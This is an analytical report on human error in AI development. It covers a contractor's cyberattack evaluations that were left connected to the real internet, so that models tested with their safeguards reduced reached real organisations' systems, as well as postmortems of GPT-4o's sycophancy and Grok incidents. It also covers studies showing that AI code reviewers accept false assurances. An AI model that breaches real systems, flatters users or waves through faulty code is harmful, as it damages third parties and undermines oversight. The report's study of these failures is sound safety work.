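Irregular, an Israeli company with about 50 employees, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Its clients include Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In a typical test, a model has to break into a simulated company and find a hidden piece of information. In several such tests, the environment was connected to the real internet, which the clients did not expect, and models gained access to real organisations' systems.

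Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, and neither company knew that this was false. In the case that affected most of the clients, Irregular's engineers made a further error by giving the simulated company an invented name that matched a real web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts this down to "human oversight". The company usually checks invented names, but this domain was obscure and the check missed it. Someone could also register a name after engineers have chosen it, so Irregular plans to repeat the check before each run. It could also use endings such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them, though this would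 make the simulation less realistic.

The same contractor passed the fault on to several clients. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its case on 4 August. Meta confirmed one the next day, and EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) dates the test to early July. Google's case became public in September and concerned a test in May. Globes' Hebrew edition describes the same two faults in Google's case, a confusing name and an unintended route to the internet. All four competitors had relied on one company's set-up, so they did not provide four separate chances to catch the error.

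Monitoring could have caught the problem, and Anthropic writes that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. Irregular replies that this is difficult because a test of hacking skills involves a lot of suspicious activity by design. It would have been easier for an engineer to check before the first run whether the test machine could open a public website.

Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the first day of the review, and told Irregular four days later. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that its automated search had missed, including a fourth case from January 2026. If the same fault caused all four cases, it lasted at least six months. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's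 chief executive, Dan Lahav, told an audience in November that the problem "was solved during the same day". That can only refer to how long the repair took, not how long the connection had been open.

The UK AI Security Institute had a related problem in July but detected it much faster. It had deliberately given models internet access without telling them exactly how they could use it. OpenAI reports that the institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and that the institute contained the activity within about an hour.

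### Developer or contractor

In a statement that Willison quotes from CNN, Meta refers to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic also mentions Irregular's environment, but says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a blameless postmortem culture. In such a culture, investigators look for weaknesses in the process rather than punish the person who made the error, so that people will report errors freely.

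There is a good argument for Anthropic's position. AI companies often switch off a model's safeguards for these tests to measure what it can do without them, which Anthropic says is safe only if the environment is properly contained. Removing the other barriers left the developer dependent on the one that the contractor controlled, and the developer could have checked that barrier first. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised a similar point about Meta, asking about the company's own containment, its monitoring and its rules for authorising tests with reduced safeguards.

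That doesn't excuse Irregular, which built the environment and was best placed to know how it worked. But a contract that defines only the permitted targets wouldn't be enough. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that such contracts assume the environment behaves as both sides think it does. It proposes recording every evaluation's configuration so that a client can later find out whether a fault affected its tests. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its clients, and according to Semafor it has cut off all internet access for the models it tests. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, isolation and monitoring with outside testers.

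### Slips, lapses and mistakes

| Case | What people did | Class of error | How long the fault lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, routing | Not disclosed | Unknown | 30 days before the fix |
| Claude, stray characters | Misconfigured servers | Unknown | 8 days |
| Claude, token selection | Removed a workaround they thought unnecessary | Mistake | Up to two and a half weeks |
| GPT-4o | Launched despite testers' unease | Mistake | About 5 days |
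| Grok | Reactivated old instructions | Unknown | 16 hours |
| Security tests, connection | Left internet access open | Lapse or mistake | Probably six months or more |
| Security tests, name | Missed a matching domain | Probably a lapse or mistake | Not disclosed |

Only the reports of the two clear mistakes include what people believed at the time. For most of the others, the companies use words such as "misconfiguration", which describe the fault but not the human error that caused it. An engineer at Irregular may have forgotten to close the connection, or may have left it open on purpose, believing that the client wanted a realistic test. Lahav has described the incident as both a misunderstanding and an error in setting up the isolation, which doesn't settle the question. A checklist could help prevent the first kind of error, but preventing the second would require talking to the client.

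How long each fault lasted seems to depend more on who could see it than on the kind of error. Grok's posts were public and unmistakable, and xAI stopped them within a day. Flattery took several days to become obvious, and slightly worse answers took weeks. The open connection was in private tests, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but if this one holds, faults in internal testing would tend to last longer because the public never sees them.

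### The limits of incident reports

These cases don't provide enough information to calculate a rate of human error. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular gives a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. These numbers measure how often a fault led to an incident, not how often people made the error. One wrong setting may apply to thousands of runs, most of which may end without harm. To calculate a rate of human error, we would need to know how many environments engineers set up and how many they set up wrongly, including those where nothing happened. Similarly, OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, but not how many smaller decisions its staff made correctly.

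Companies also choose what to disclose and how to count it, and different counts can give very different impressions of the same fault. Anthropic had said on its status page that the routing fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, as Willison noted at the time. In its postmortem, the company added that about 30% of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Both statements can be true. If every request has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who makes 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of being affected at least once.

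OpenAI's explanation changed too. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, it described the testers' doubts and the decision to launch anyway. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage. A researcher who classified the incident from the first account alone would have recorded a problem with the training signal and missed the release decision.

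Some cases become public only because of journalists. Meta confirmed its incident after Mann reported it in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. According to The Record, Irregular hasn't said how many incidents there were in total. Irregular says they all stem from one issue in a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. These gaps carry over into public databases. The AI Incident Database dates Meta's incident to 5 August, the day the company confirmed it, although the test took place about a month earlier.

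Human error can also be a convenient explanation, because a wrong setting sounds easier to fix than a model that its developers can't control, and it may worry customers and regulators less. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and xAI blamed Grok's instructions rather than the underlying model. Both explanations may be right, but outsiders would need the companies' records to check them.

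Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. It is easy to say that OpenAI should have listened to its testers, but we don't know how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious problem, and testers express unease about 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. The chance that an update is bad, given that testers are uneasy, is then

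$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.3} \approx 12\%$$

so launching anyway would turn out well about seven times in eight. Blocking the launch could still be the better policy if a bad update does much more harm than a delay. But one bad outcome can't show that the decision was unreasonable on what OpenAI knew. To find out, the company would have to compare testers' comments on all its updates with what happened afterwards.

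The postmortems contain almost nothing about fatigue. None mentions sleep or working hours, although aviation accident investigators routinely ask how much a crew had slept. Blameless investigation allows such questions, since it only rules out punishment. The time of an incident is not a reliable sign of fatigue. xAI's update went live at about 11 p.m., but an engineer could have written it that afternoon. OpenAI's staff were working late on a Sunday night because of a fault that already existed, so the late hours did not cause it.

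The closest thing to evidence is Lahav's remark that time pressure contributed to Irregular's error. His company usually has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation, and an earlier Globes report says the problem came to light during an intense period of work for its staff. That fits HEART's high multiplier for a shortage of time. However, the staff may have set up the faulty environment months earlier, and Irregular hasn't published who configured it, when, or against what deadline.

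## Studies of developers who supervise AI-written code

Postmortems mostly describe errors that people made in their own work. But models now write most of the new code at AI companies, and developers increasingly instruct them and check the result. In this job, a developer's error is often failing to notice a fault in the model's code.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives Google's figure for April 2026, up from 25% in October 2024, and adds that human developers then review the code. Both companies sell AI models and report their own figures, and outsiders can't check how they count AI-written lines that a person later edited. The share elsewhere may be much lower. In January 2026,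 Fortune cited a study in Science that attributed about 29% of Python functions on GitHub in the US to AI.

Some developers no longer read much AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The paper also cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library, and those who used AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, the skills a supervisor needs.

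### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Liu and Gao (2026) explain in *Trusting the Tool* that automation bias leads to errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. A developer who changes a correct minus sign because an AI reviewer flagged it has made an error of commission. She makes an error of omission if the reviewer misses a reversed sign and she approves the change without looking.

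Errors of omission don't necessarily make a tool harmful. Suppose a developer working alone misses 40% of faults and an AI reviewer misses 20%. If their misses are independent and she reads everything, 8% of faults get past both. If she looks only at what the tool flags, 20% get through, which is still half of what she missed alone. The danger is greater for faults the tool is bad at finding, such as code that correctly follows a wrong instruction, because she might have caught those if she had kept reading everything.

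### Fourteen developers and their assistants

In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) observed seven students and seven professionals who used large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Each participant worked on a project of their choice for an hour over Zoom while thinking aloud, then answered questions about what they had done. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, 808 of which involved an LLM, and discussed which biases each action showed until they agreed.

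For the list of biases, they started with 239 from an earlier review and Wikipedia. With a cognitive psychologist, they cut these to 90 and sorted them into 15 categories. They found at least one bias in 56.4% of the LLM actions (456 of 808). From their counts, the share for the other actions was 43.7%. (The abstract mistakenly says that LLM interactions account for 56.4% of all biased actions. The correct figure is 46.4%.)

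The most common category in LLM actions was "instant gratification", with 156 cases. In one, a student pasted in styling code that he wasn't sure would work, and it broke his page. The next, with 102 cases, was "suggester preference", which includes automation bias. Developers in these cases favoured a suggestion because it came from an automated system. One professional who didn't want to deal with HTML copied a complete solution from ChatGPT without reviewing it, and when it failed he did the same with another assistant. "Humanization", or treating the tool as a person, appeared in 14 actions, including some in which developers thanked the tool.

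Not all of these biases are new. Instant gratification includes a preference for quick rewards, which the earlier study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues classified as convenience. The two studies share two authors and much of their method, so the second isn't an independent check on the first. The second study has the same weaknesses, including that the researchers who labeled the actions could see how each one turned out. Developers also chose when to ask an LLM. If they asked about the harder parts of their work, the difficulty may explain some of the extra bias.

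The two studies can be compared because they share a method. Zhou and colleagues first coded their recordings with the ten older categories and found bias in 47.1% of actions, close to the 45.7% in the earlier study. But "subconscious action", in which a developer leaves the judgement to a tool, rose from 76 of 2,084 actions to 338 of 2,013. The size of this increase is uncertain because the participants and coders differed, but an increase would be expected if assistants encourage automation bias.

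The link between bias and undone work almost disappeared. With the older categories, developers undid 27% of biased actions and 23% of the others, a difference that could be chance (p = .058). In the earlier study, they undid 80% and 31%. With the new categories, developers undid 29.8% of the biased LLM actions and, by subtraction, 29.0% of the unbiased ones. Fixation was the clearest exception, with 43.4% of actions undone. One developer kept rerunning the same code and blaming the programming environment when the actual problem was a wrong file path.

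The new coders may have relied less on outcomes when they judged bias, which would make their labels more trustworthy. Developers may also have accepted faulty code that caused no trouble within the hour. Nobody tracked the code afterwards in either study, so we can't tell.

### Misjudging one's own speed

Developers who can't tell whether an AI assistant helps them may also misjudge how carefully they check its work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at METR on whether developers can tell if AI helps them, published as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

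Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. This measurement was based on times the developers themselves had reported for each task.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. Judging the effect of AI is harder because nobody does the same task both ways. Judging one's own reviews is harder still, since a reviewer usually doesn't find out about the faults she missed. Extending the trial's findings from speed to care in reviewing is an inference, because the trial did not count faults. The researchers found that the submitted code was of similar quality with and without AI.

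The slowdown result is out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported a second experiment with 57 developers and later tools. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. METR therefore considers these results very weak evidence about the size of the speedup.

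The finding that people estimate their own speedup poorly has held up better than the slowdown, and METR (2025) called it a much more robust conclusion. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents' median estimate of their gain in speed was a factor of three. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

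### Twice the output at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
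| Median size in changed lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09, but some of that increase reflects a general trend at the company. When He and colleagues compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of other developers in the same month, they estimated a factor of 1.46. Some of that increase may also have causes other than AI, because developers chose when and how much to use it.

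Total volume grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. If the table's percentages cover the same periods as that growth, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, and the number that received a written human comment rose by about two thirds. The company's reviewers did more work than before but covered a smaller share of the code.

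Developers worked faster but were also active on more days, 15.2 a month instead of 14.1, and off-hours activity rose from 7% to 11%. He and colleagues did not measure fatigue, but these numbers give no reason to think AI left reviewers better rested.

### What a flat revert rate can hide

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, often because the earlier one caused a problem. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly at this company. The merge rate stayed roughly flat, going from 91% to 85%, but it is a poor measure of quality once review has become more lenient.

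Review may have remained sound because AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for and people spent their time on the changes that needed it. Some of the data support this. After adjusting for size, author and month, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. They were also no less likely to get a human review.

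But reverts count only the faults that someone noticed. Let $d$ be the share of changes with a fault, $m$ the share of those faults that review misses, and $n$ the share of missed faults that someone notices and reverts during the study. Then

$$\text{revert rate} = d\,m\,n, \qquad \text{faults left in place} = d\,m\,(1-n)$$

Suppose 10% of changes have a fault, review misses 40% of those, and developers later revert a quarter of the missed ones. The revert rate is 1%, and 3% of changes keep an undetected fault. If review becomes less thorough and misses 60%, and developers who know the code less well revert only a sixth of the missed faults, the revert rate is still 1%, but the share of changes with an undetected fault rises to 5%.

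The study may also have been too short to catch long-lasting faults. It ended ten months after the new target, and its check for follow-up repairs covered only the 14 days after a merge. The faults that Eyolfson and colleagues traced in Linux had lasted 1.38 years on average. Rapid growth also lowers the monthly revert share, because late reverts are counted against a later month's larger volume of changes. If volume grows by about 9% a month and a typical revert comes three months after the original change, the monthly share understates the rate at which changes are reverted by more than a fifth.

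The data on bug fixes are less reassuring than the data on reverts. At the usage levels of April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The extra fixes may address old faults that developers finally had time for, or new faults in AI-written code, and He and colleagues couldn't tell which. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they don't rule out hidden problems. That seems right, though it is a weaker claim than saying that review still works.

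Open-source projects show a similar decline in review, though studies measure it differently. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents received more comments on average than those from people, although developers merged them faster. In leading open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found more code and fewer human review comments per line. These results are compatible if AI-written changes are larger, because a long change can get more comments in total while most of its lines get none.

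### AI models as reviewers

AI companies have responded to the shortage of human attention by automating code review too. Fortune (2026) reported in June that review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic and that the company had assigned a team of Claude instances to it. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, an automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed code change there.

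There is a good case for having AI models review code. A model doesn't get tired, and it can read every line of every change when people can't. Fregnan and colleagues found that human reviewers often miss faults even in a short change, so an AI reviewer doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. HotHardware reports that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's security programme, has used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and other software. Human reviewers had presumably missed many of them. The total shows that models can find faults people miss, but it doesn't show what share of faults they catch, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the model overlooked.

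Controlled tests of AI models show weaknesses that resemble automation bias in people. Liu and Gao had models audit pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a known vulnerability and one with the vulnerability repaired. In a preliminary test, a DeepSeek model judged both functions correctly in 10 of 30 pairs, while random guessing would average 7.5. The test presented each function in isolation, so the model may do better when given a whole project.

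The main experiment covered 916 pairs and 11 model configurations. The researchers added notes, some of them false, that supposedly came from an analysis tool. False assurances that a missing safety check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms about repaired functions never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. They often accepted assurances without checking them against the code, even though they had access to it. An AI reviewer might therefore accept a coding agent's false claim that it has validated an input. A developer who then relies on the reviewer's approval also makes an error of omission.

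Asking the models to be more careful did not reliably help. Having one model verify each note in a separate step recovered 12 points of accuracy under false assurances (p = .002). The gain for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The way people phrase a question can also bias a model's answer. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli, 2026) tested this with a benchmark of paired software dilemmas. The two versions in each pair have the same logical answer, but one contains a biasing phrase, such as a remark that an option had worked before. The share of cases in which these phrases changed models' decisions ranged from 5.9% for anchoring bias to 35.3% for hindsight bias. The new tests used small or cheap models, so the rates may not apply to leading models.

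In those tests, telling a model to avoid cognitive bias did not significantly reduce any of the eight biases. Fischhoff had similarly found that warnings rarely work on people. Having the model state the relevant engineering practices before it answered cut its overall sensitivity to biased wording by about half.

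## Trials of methods that change how people work

Telling people to be careful did little to help the engineers and AI reviewers in these experiments. Managers can also train developers to recognise bias, give reviewers a procedure, limit working hours, or make it safe to report an error.

### A workshop on bias

Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen tested training on professional developers in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*. Each developer first answered an anchoring question about their last project. Half of them, chosen at random, had to say whether they had written more than 1 line of code per hour, and the other half whether they had written fewer than 200. All of them then estimated how many lines per hour they had written. Neither number in the anchoring questions is evidence of how fast a developer worked, so the two groups should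 give similar estimates.

Of the 410 developers, 118 had just attended a two- to three-hour workshop on overconfidence, anchoring and other biases. The workshop included an example task with some personal feedback, so it combined the second and third of Fischhoff's four methods. The table gives average estimates in lines per hour, leaving out the highest and lowest fifth of each group. It covers 272 developers because the researchers excluded three countries where estimates were unusually high or low.

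| | Asked about 200 lines | Asked about 1 line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No workshop | 86.4 | 13.1 | 73.4 |
| Workshop | 31.4 | 10.2 | 21.2 |

The workshop group's gap was 71% smaller, which is a large effect for an afternoon's training. Even so, developers who had just heard about anchoring still gave estimates three times as high after the high number as after the low one. (The abstract gives effect sizes of 1.19 and 0.72, which look like anchoring before and after the workshop. The second figure actually measures how far the workshop lowered estimates overall.)

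It isn't clear that the workshop made anyone less anchored. If it had weakened the effect of both numbers, estimates in the low group should have risen, but they were slightly lower. The workshop may instead have made developers more modest about their productivity, which would also shrink the gap between the groups. Nobody knew the developers' actual productivity, so the experiment can't show whose estimates were more accurate.

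The researchers also didn't assign the workshop at random. All the New Zealanders attended it and none of the Romanians did, so differences between the companies may explain some of the difference in results. The test came immediately after the workshop, while anchoring was still fresh in participants' minds. Shepperd and colleagues did not test anyone later, and they write that the effect may well be temporary. The earlier studies they cite had mixed results. Training reduced several biases a little in one, teaching did not help emergency doctors in another, and training helped with overconfidence but not with anchoring in a third.

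A company could settle the question for itself by giving the workshop to randomly chosen teams and, three months later, comparing every team's estimates with the time the work took. Until someone does, I would trust procedures such as planning poker more, because they don't depend on anyone remembering a lesson.

### Inspections and review coverage

Michael Fagan developed the best-known procedure for checking code at IBM in the 1970s. In its later form, a Fagan inspection has six steps:

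1. Planning: a moderator checks that the material is ready and chooses a small team.
2. Overview: the author explains what the code is for.
3. Preparation: each member studies it alone, often with a list of common faults.
4. Meeting: someone other than the author paraphrases the code piece by piece, while the others look for faults. They record faults but don't discuss repairs.
5. Rework: the author repairs the faults.
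6. Follow-up: the moderator checks the repairs and can call another inspection.

A reader paraphrasing OpenAI's reward code aloud in 2019 would have had to say whether a high number meant good or bad text, and a colleague who believed the opposite could have objected. That works only if someone in the meeting knows what the code should do. If everyone shares the same wrong belief, the meeting adds little, as the calculation for two correlated reviewers showed.

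Fagan reported fewer faults and higher productivity, but his evidence came from comparing projects at IBM without random assignment. Most companies now use a lighter kind of code review, with no meeting. In 2014, Shane McIntosh and colleagues studied whether this kind of review was associated with fewer faults in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They compared review coverage, the share of changes to a component that someone had reviewed, with the defects reported after release.

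Components with low review coverage or little participation in reviews tended to have more defects, even after the researchers allowed for factors such as size and complexity. Some components with high coverage still had many defects. A reviewer who approves everything without comment raises coverage but finds no defects. This is one reason to worry about the company that He and colleagues studied, where reviews and written comments from human reviewers both became rarer. But McIntosh's data are observational, and teams that skip reviews may also skip tests. If so, more review alone would reduce defects by less than the comparison suggests.

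### Checklists for reviewers

A checklist replaces memory, so it should work best against lapses. *Less is More* (2022) describes an online experiment on whether a checklist helps reviewers find security vulnerabilities. Some participants received only an instruction to pay attention to security. Others also received a security checklist, and another group received one tailored to the code they were reviewing. The software warned participants about unresolved items, so few could have ignored the list.

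The instruction made reviewers much more likely to find a vulnerability, and neither checklist significantly improved on the instruction alone. The size of the effect is surprising, because a reminder did little to reduce bias among the AI engineers in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues. A plausible explanation is that many reviewers already knew what a vulnerability looks like and only had to look for one, whereas the engineers needed a statistical technique that most of them did not understand. For reward code, "check the sign" may therefore be a useful instruction, while "check that the objective is right" may not be.

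The main doubt is whether the effect would last in daily work. A participant reviews one change with one instruction, but a developer who sees the same line above every change for a year will probably stop reading it. The developer may also have to follow instructions about speed, privacy and style. Focusing on one kind of fault could also make reviewers miss others, though Fregnan and colleagues mention one experiment in which a comment pointing out a bug did not make reviewers overlook bugs of other types.

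Another experiment, *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, compared unguided review, review with a checklist, and review with a checklist that led reviewers through the code in a set order. The results were mixed, and most participants had little experience of reviewing. Guidance designed for novices may not suit experts, since *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed highly recommended reviewers and found that they chose their approach as they went.

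Managers may help reviewers by asking developers to split large code changes into smaller ones. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which large, complex changes made reviews worse, and reviewers with more working memory were better at finding faults spread over several places in the code.

Alebachew and Brown propose something more ambitious, detecting bias from reviewers' eye movements during the review, but they have not yet tested the idea. They plan to show people code with randomly assigned authors and train a model to recognise biased reviewing. They are mainly concerned with prejudice against the author, not a tendency to miss faults. In an earlier experiment that they cite, reviewers were more likely to reject the same change if it supposedly came from a woman or a program than if it supposedly came from a man. Prejudice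 against machine-written code is almost the reverse of automation bias, so a detector trained on one could easily miss the other.

### Shorter shifts for hospital doctors

There is no good trial of shorter working hours in software, so the best evidence comes from junior doctors. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) studied first-year doctors in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. They worked up to 34 hours in a row on the traditional schedule but at most about 16 on the new one, when they also slept nearly an hour more per day. Each doctor worked one schedule in each unit, and the pairing was random.

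Other doctors followed the interns day and night and recorded suspected errors. Two reviewers who didn't know which schedule an intern was on then classified each one. The interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the long shifts and 100.1 on the short ones, or 26% fewer. Serious diagnostic errors, which include misreading a test, fell from 18.6 to 3.3. This is some evidence that sleep loss impairs reasoning, although a tired doctor can also misread a test through inattention.

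Two much larger trials found no such benefit, but they measured different outcomes. The FIRST trial randomly assigned 117 American surgical training programmes to keep the existing limits on shifts or to waive them. The share of patients who died or had serious complications was 9.0% with the limits and 9.1% without. The iCOMPARE trial did the same with 63 internal medicine programmes. The share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.7% to 12.2% with the limits and from 12.6% to 12.5% without them.

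The iCOMPARE researchers decided in advance to accept flexible hours if the change in the death rate was less than one percentage point worse. The upper limit of their estimate was 0.93 points, so the result passed, but it doesn't rule out nine extra deaths per thousand patients. Deaths are also an insensitive measure of error, because staff catch many errors in time and others happen to do no harm. Even the 2004 trial found no significant difference in preventable injuries, and it was too small to detect one reliably.

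The ROSTERS result is harder to dismiss, because the trial counted serious errors in much the same way as the 2004 trial and had the same lead author. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) compared two schedules in six American intensive care units for children. Each unit worked one schedule for eight months of data collection and then switched to the other.

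| Change from long to short shifts | 2004 trial | ROSTERS |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours | 77–81 to 60–63 (scheduled) | 68.4 to 61.9 |
| Staffing | Four interns instead of three | Patients per doctor rose from 6.7 to 8.8 |
| Serious errors by the doctors studied | 136.0 to 100.1 | 79.0 to 97.1 |
| Other serious errors in the unit | 57.2 to 58.3 | 52.5 to 84.2 |

The error rates are per 1,000 patient-days, and the last row is each unit's total errors minus the doctors' errors. In ROSTERS, the doctors' errors increased by 23% in the raw data and by 53% after the researchers adjusted for site and period.

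The doctors in ROSTERS slept more and did better on tests of attention, so greater fatigue can't explain the rise. Errors by other people in the units also rose by about 60% (last row of the table), which suggests that something else changed, since the trial had altered only the junior doctors' schedule. Overloaded doctors may have passed work and confusion on to their colleagues. Observers knew which schedule was running, so they may also have found more errors under one than the other.

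### Handovers and workload

Shorter shifts mean more handovers, in which one doctor passes patients to the next and can forget to mention something. In FIRST, 46% of doctors with shift limits reported handing over patients with active problems, compared with 32% of those without. But handovers alone don't explain the error rates in ROSTERS, because handovers increased at all six hospitals, while errors rose at three, stayed about the same at two and fell at one.

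The 2004 trial had more handovers too, but its designers added an hour's overlap each evening so that the outgoing doctor could brief the incoming one under supervision. Hospitals can also improve the briefing itself. *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) describes I-PASS, a programme in nine hospitals that combined training with a fixed order for presenting information. Critical Care Alert's *Multicenter Quality Improvement Project Resulted in a 23% Reduction in Medical Errors* (2015) reports that preventable injuries also fell, by 30%. In a later group of 32 hospitals, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022), reports of harm related to handovers fell by nearly half. These studies compared hospitals before and after the programme, so other improvements may explain part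 of the drop.

Workload fits the pattern better. The three hospitals with the most patients per doctor at the start got worse, and the one with the fewest improved. When Landrigan and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients per doctor, short shifts appeared to cut errors by 46%. When they grouped the same numbers into four bands, the estimate was a 26% cut, and with three bands it was a 32% increase. Because the estimate changes direction with the number of bands, we can't use it to work out what short shifts would have done at a constant workload. The 2004 trial is better evidence on that, because its hospital had added a doctor.

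*The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) reviewed 108 studies, only eight of them randomised. Shifts of 16 hours or less were associated with 16% lower odds of patient death, but most of those studies were observational, and hospitals may have improved over the same years for other reasons. The randomised trials that could be pooled showed no significant effect of shorter shifts on deaths.

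An engineering team can learn more from the staffing in ROSTERS than from its 16-hour limit. Suppose five engineers work 80 hours a week before a release, and their company caps the week at 60. The team loses 100 of its 400 hours. If the deadline and the amount of work stay the same, each engineer has to do a third more per hour, which is almost exactly the increase in patients per doctor in ROSTERS. In HEART, time pressure can raise the error rate much more than lost sleep does, so the cap could easily lead to more errors. To avoid this, the company would need to cut the work, delay the release, or hire two more engineers, who would take time to learn the system.

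Unlike doctors, engineers can leave most of their work until morning, so capping their hours needn't create many handovers except when someone has to watch a training run overnight. For those runs, the outgoing engineer could fill in a standard note covering the run's condition, what has changed, what to do next and when to stop the run, and the incoming engineer could repeat it back.

### Reporting without blame

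In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports of errors and hazards to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details. They then remove anything that could identify the reporter, add the report to a public database and alert whoever can fix the hazard. In return for a prompt report, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate acts.

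The case for the system rests on this mechanism and on hazards that people fixed after a report, not on a trial. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but this doesn't show the system's effect because aircraft, radar and training have improved too. The number of reports can't measure the benefit either, because it depends on how many errors people make and what share of them they report. If errors fall from 100 to 80 while the share reported rises from 10% to 20%, reports go up from 10 to 16. For this reason, the hospital trials relied mainly on direct observation and used voluntary reports only as a supplement.

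AI companies have parts of such a system. Anthropic uses blameless postmortems, which Google's engineers have long promoted for failures in ordinary software, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of their own errors. California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers and to notify the state of critical safety incidents. But the law defines such incidents narrowly, and a training run with a reversed reward would not normally count. It protects employees who report dangers or violations by their employer, whereas the aviation system also protects people who report their own mistakes.

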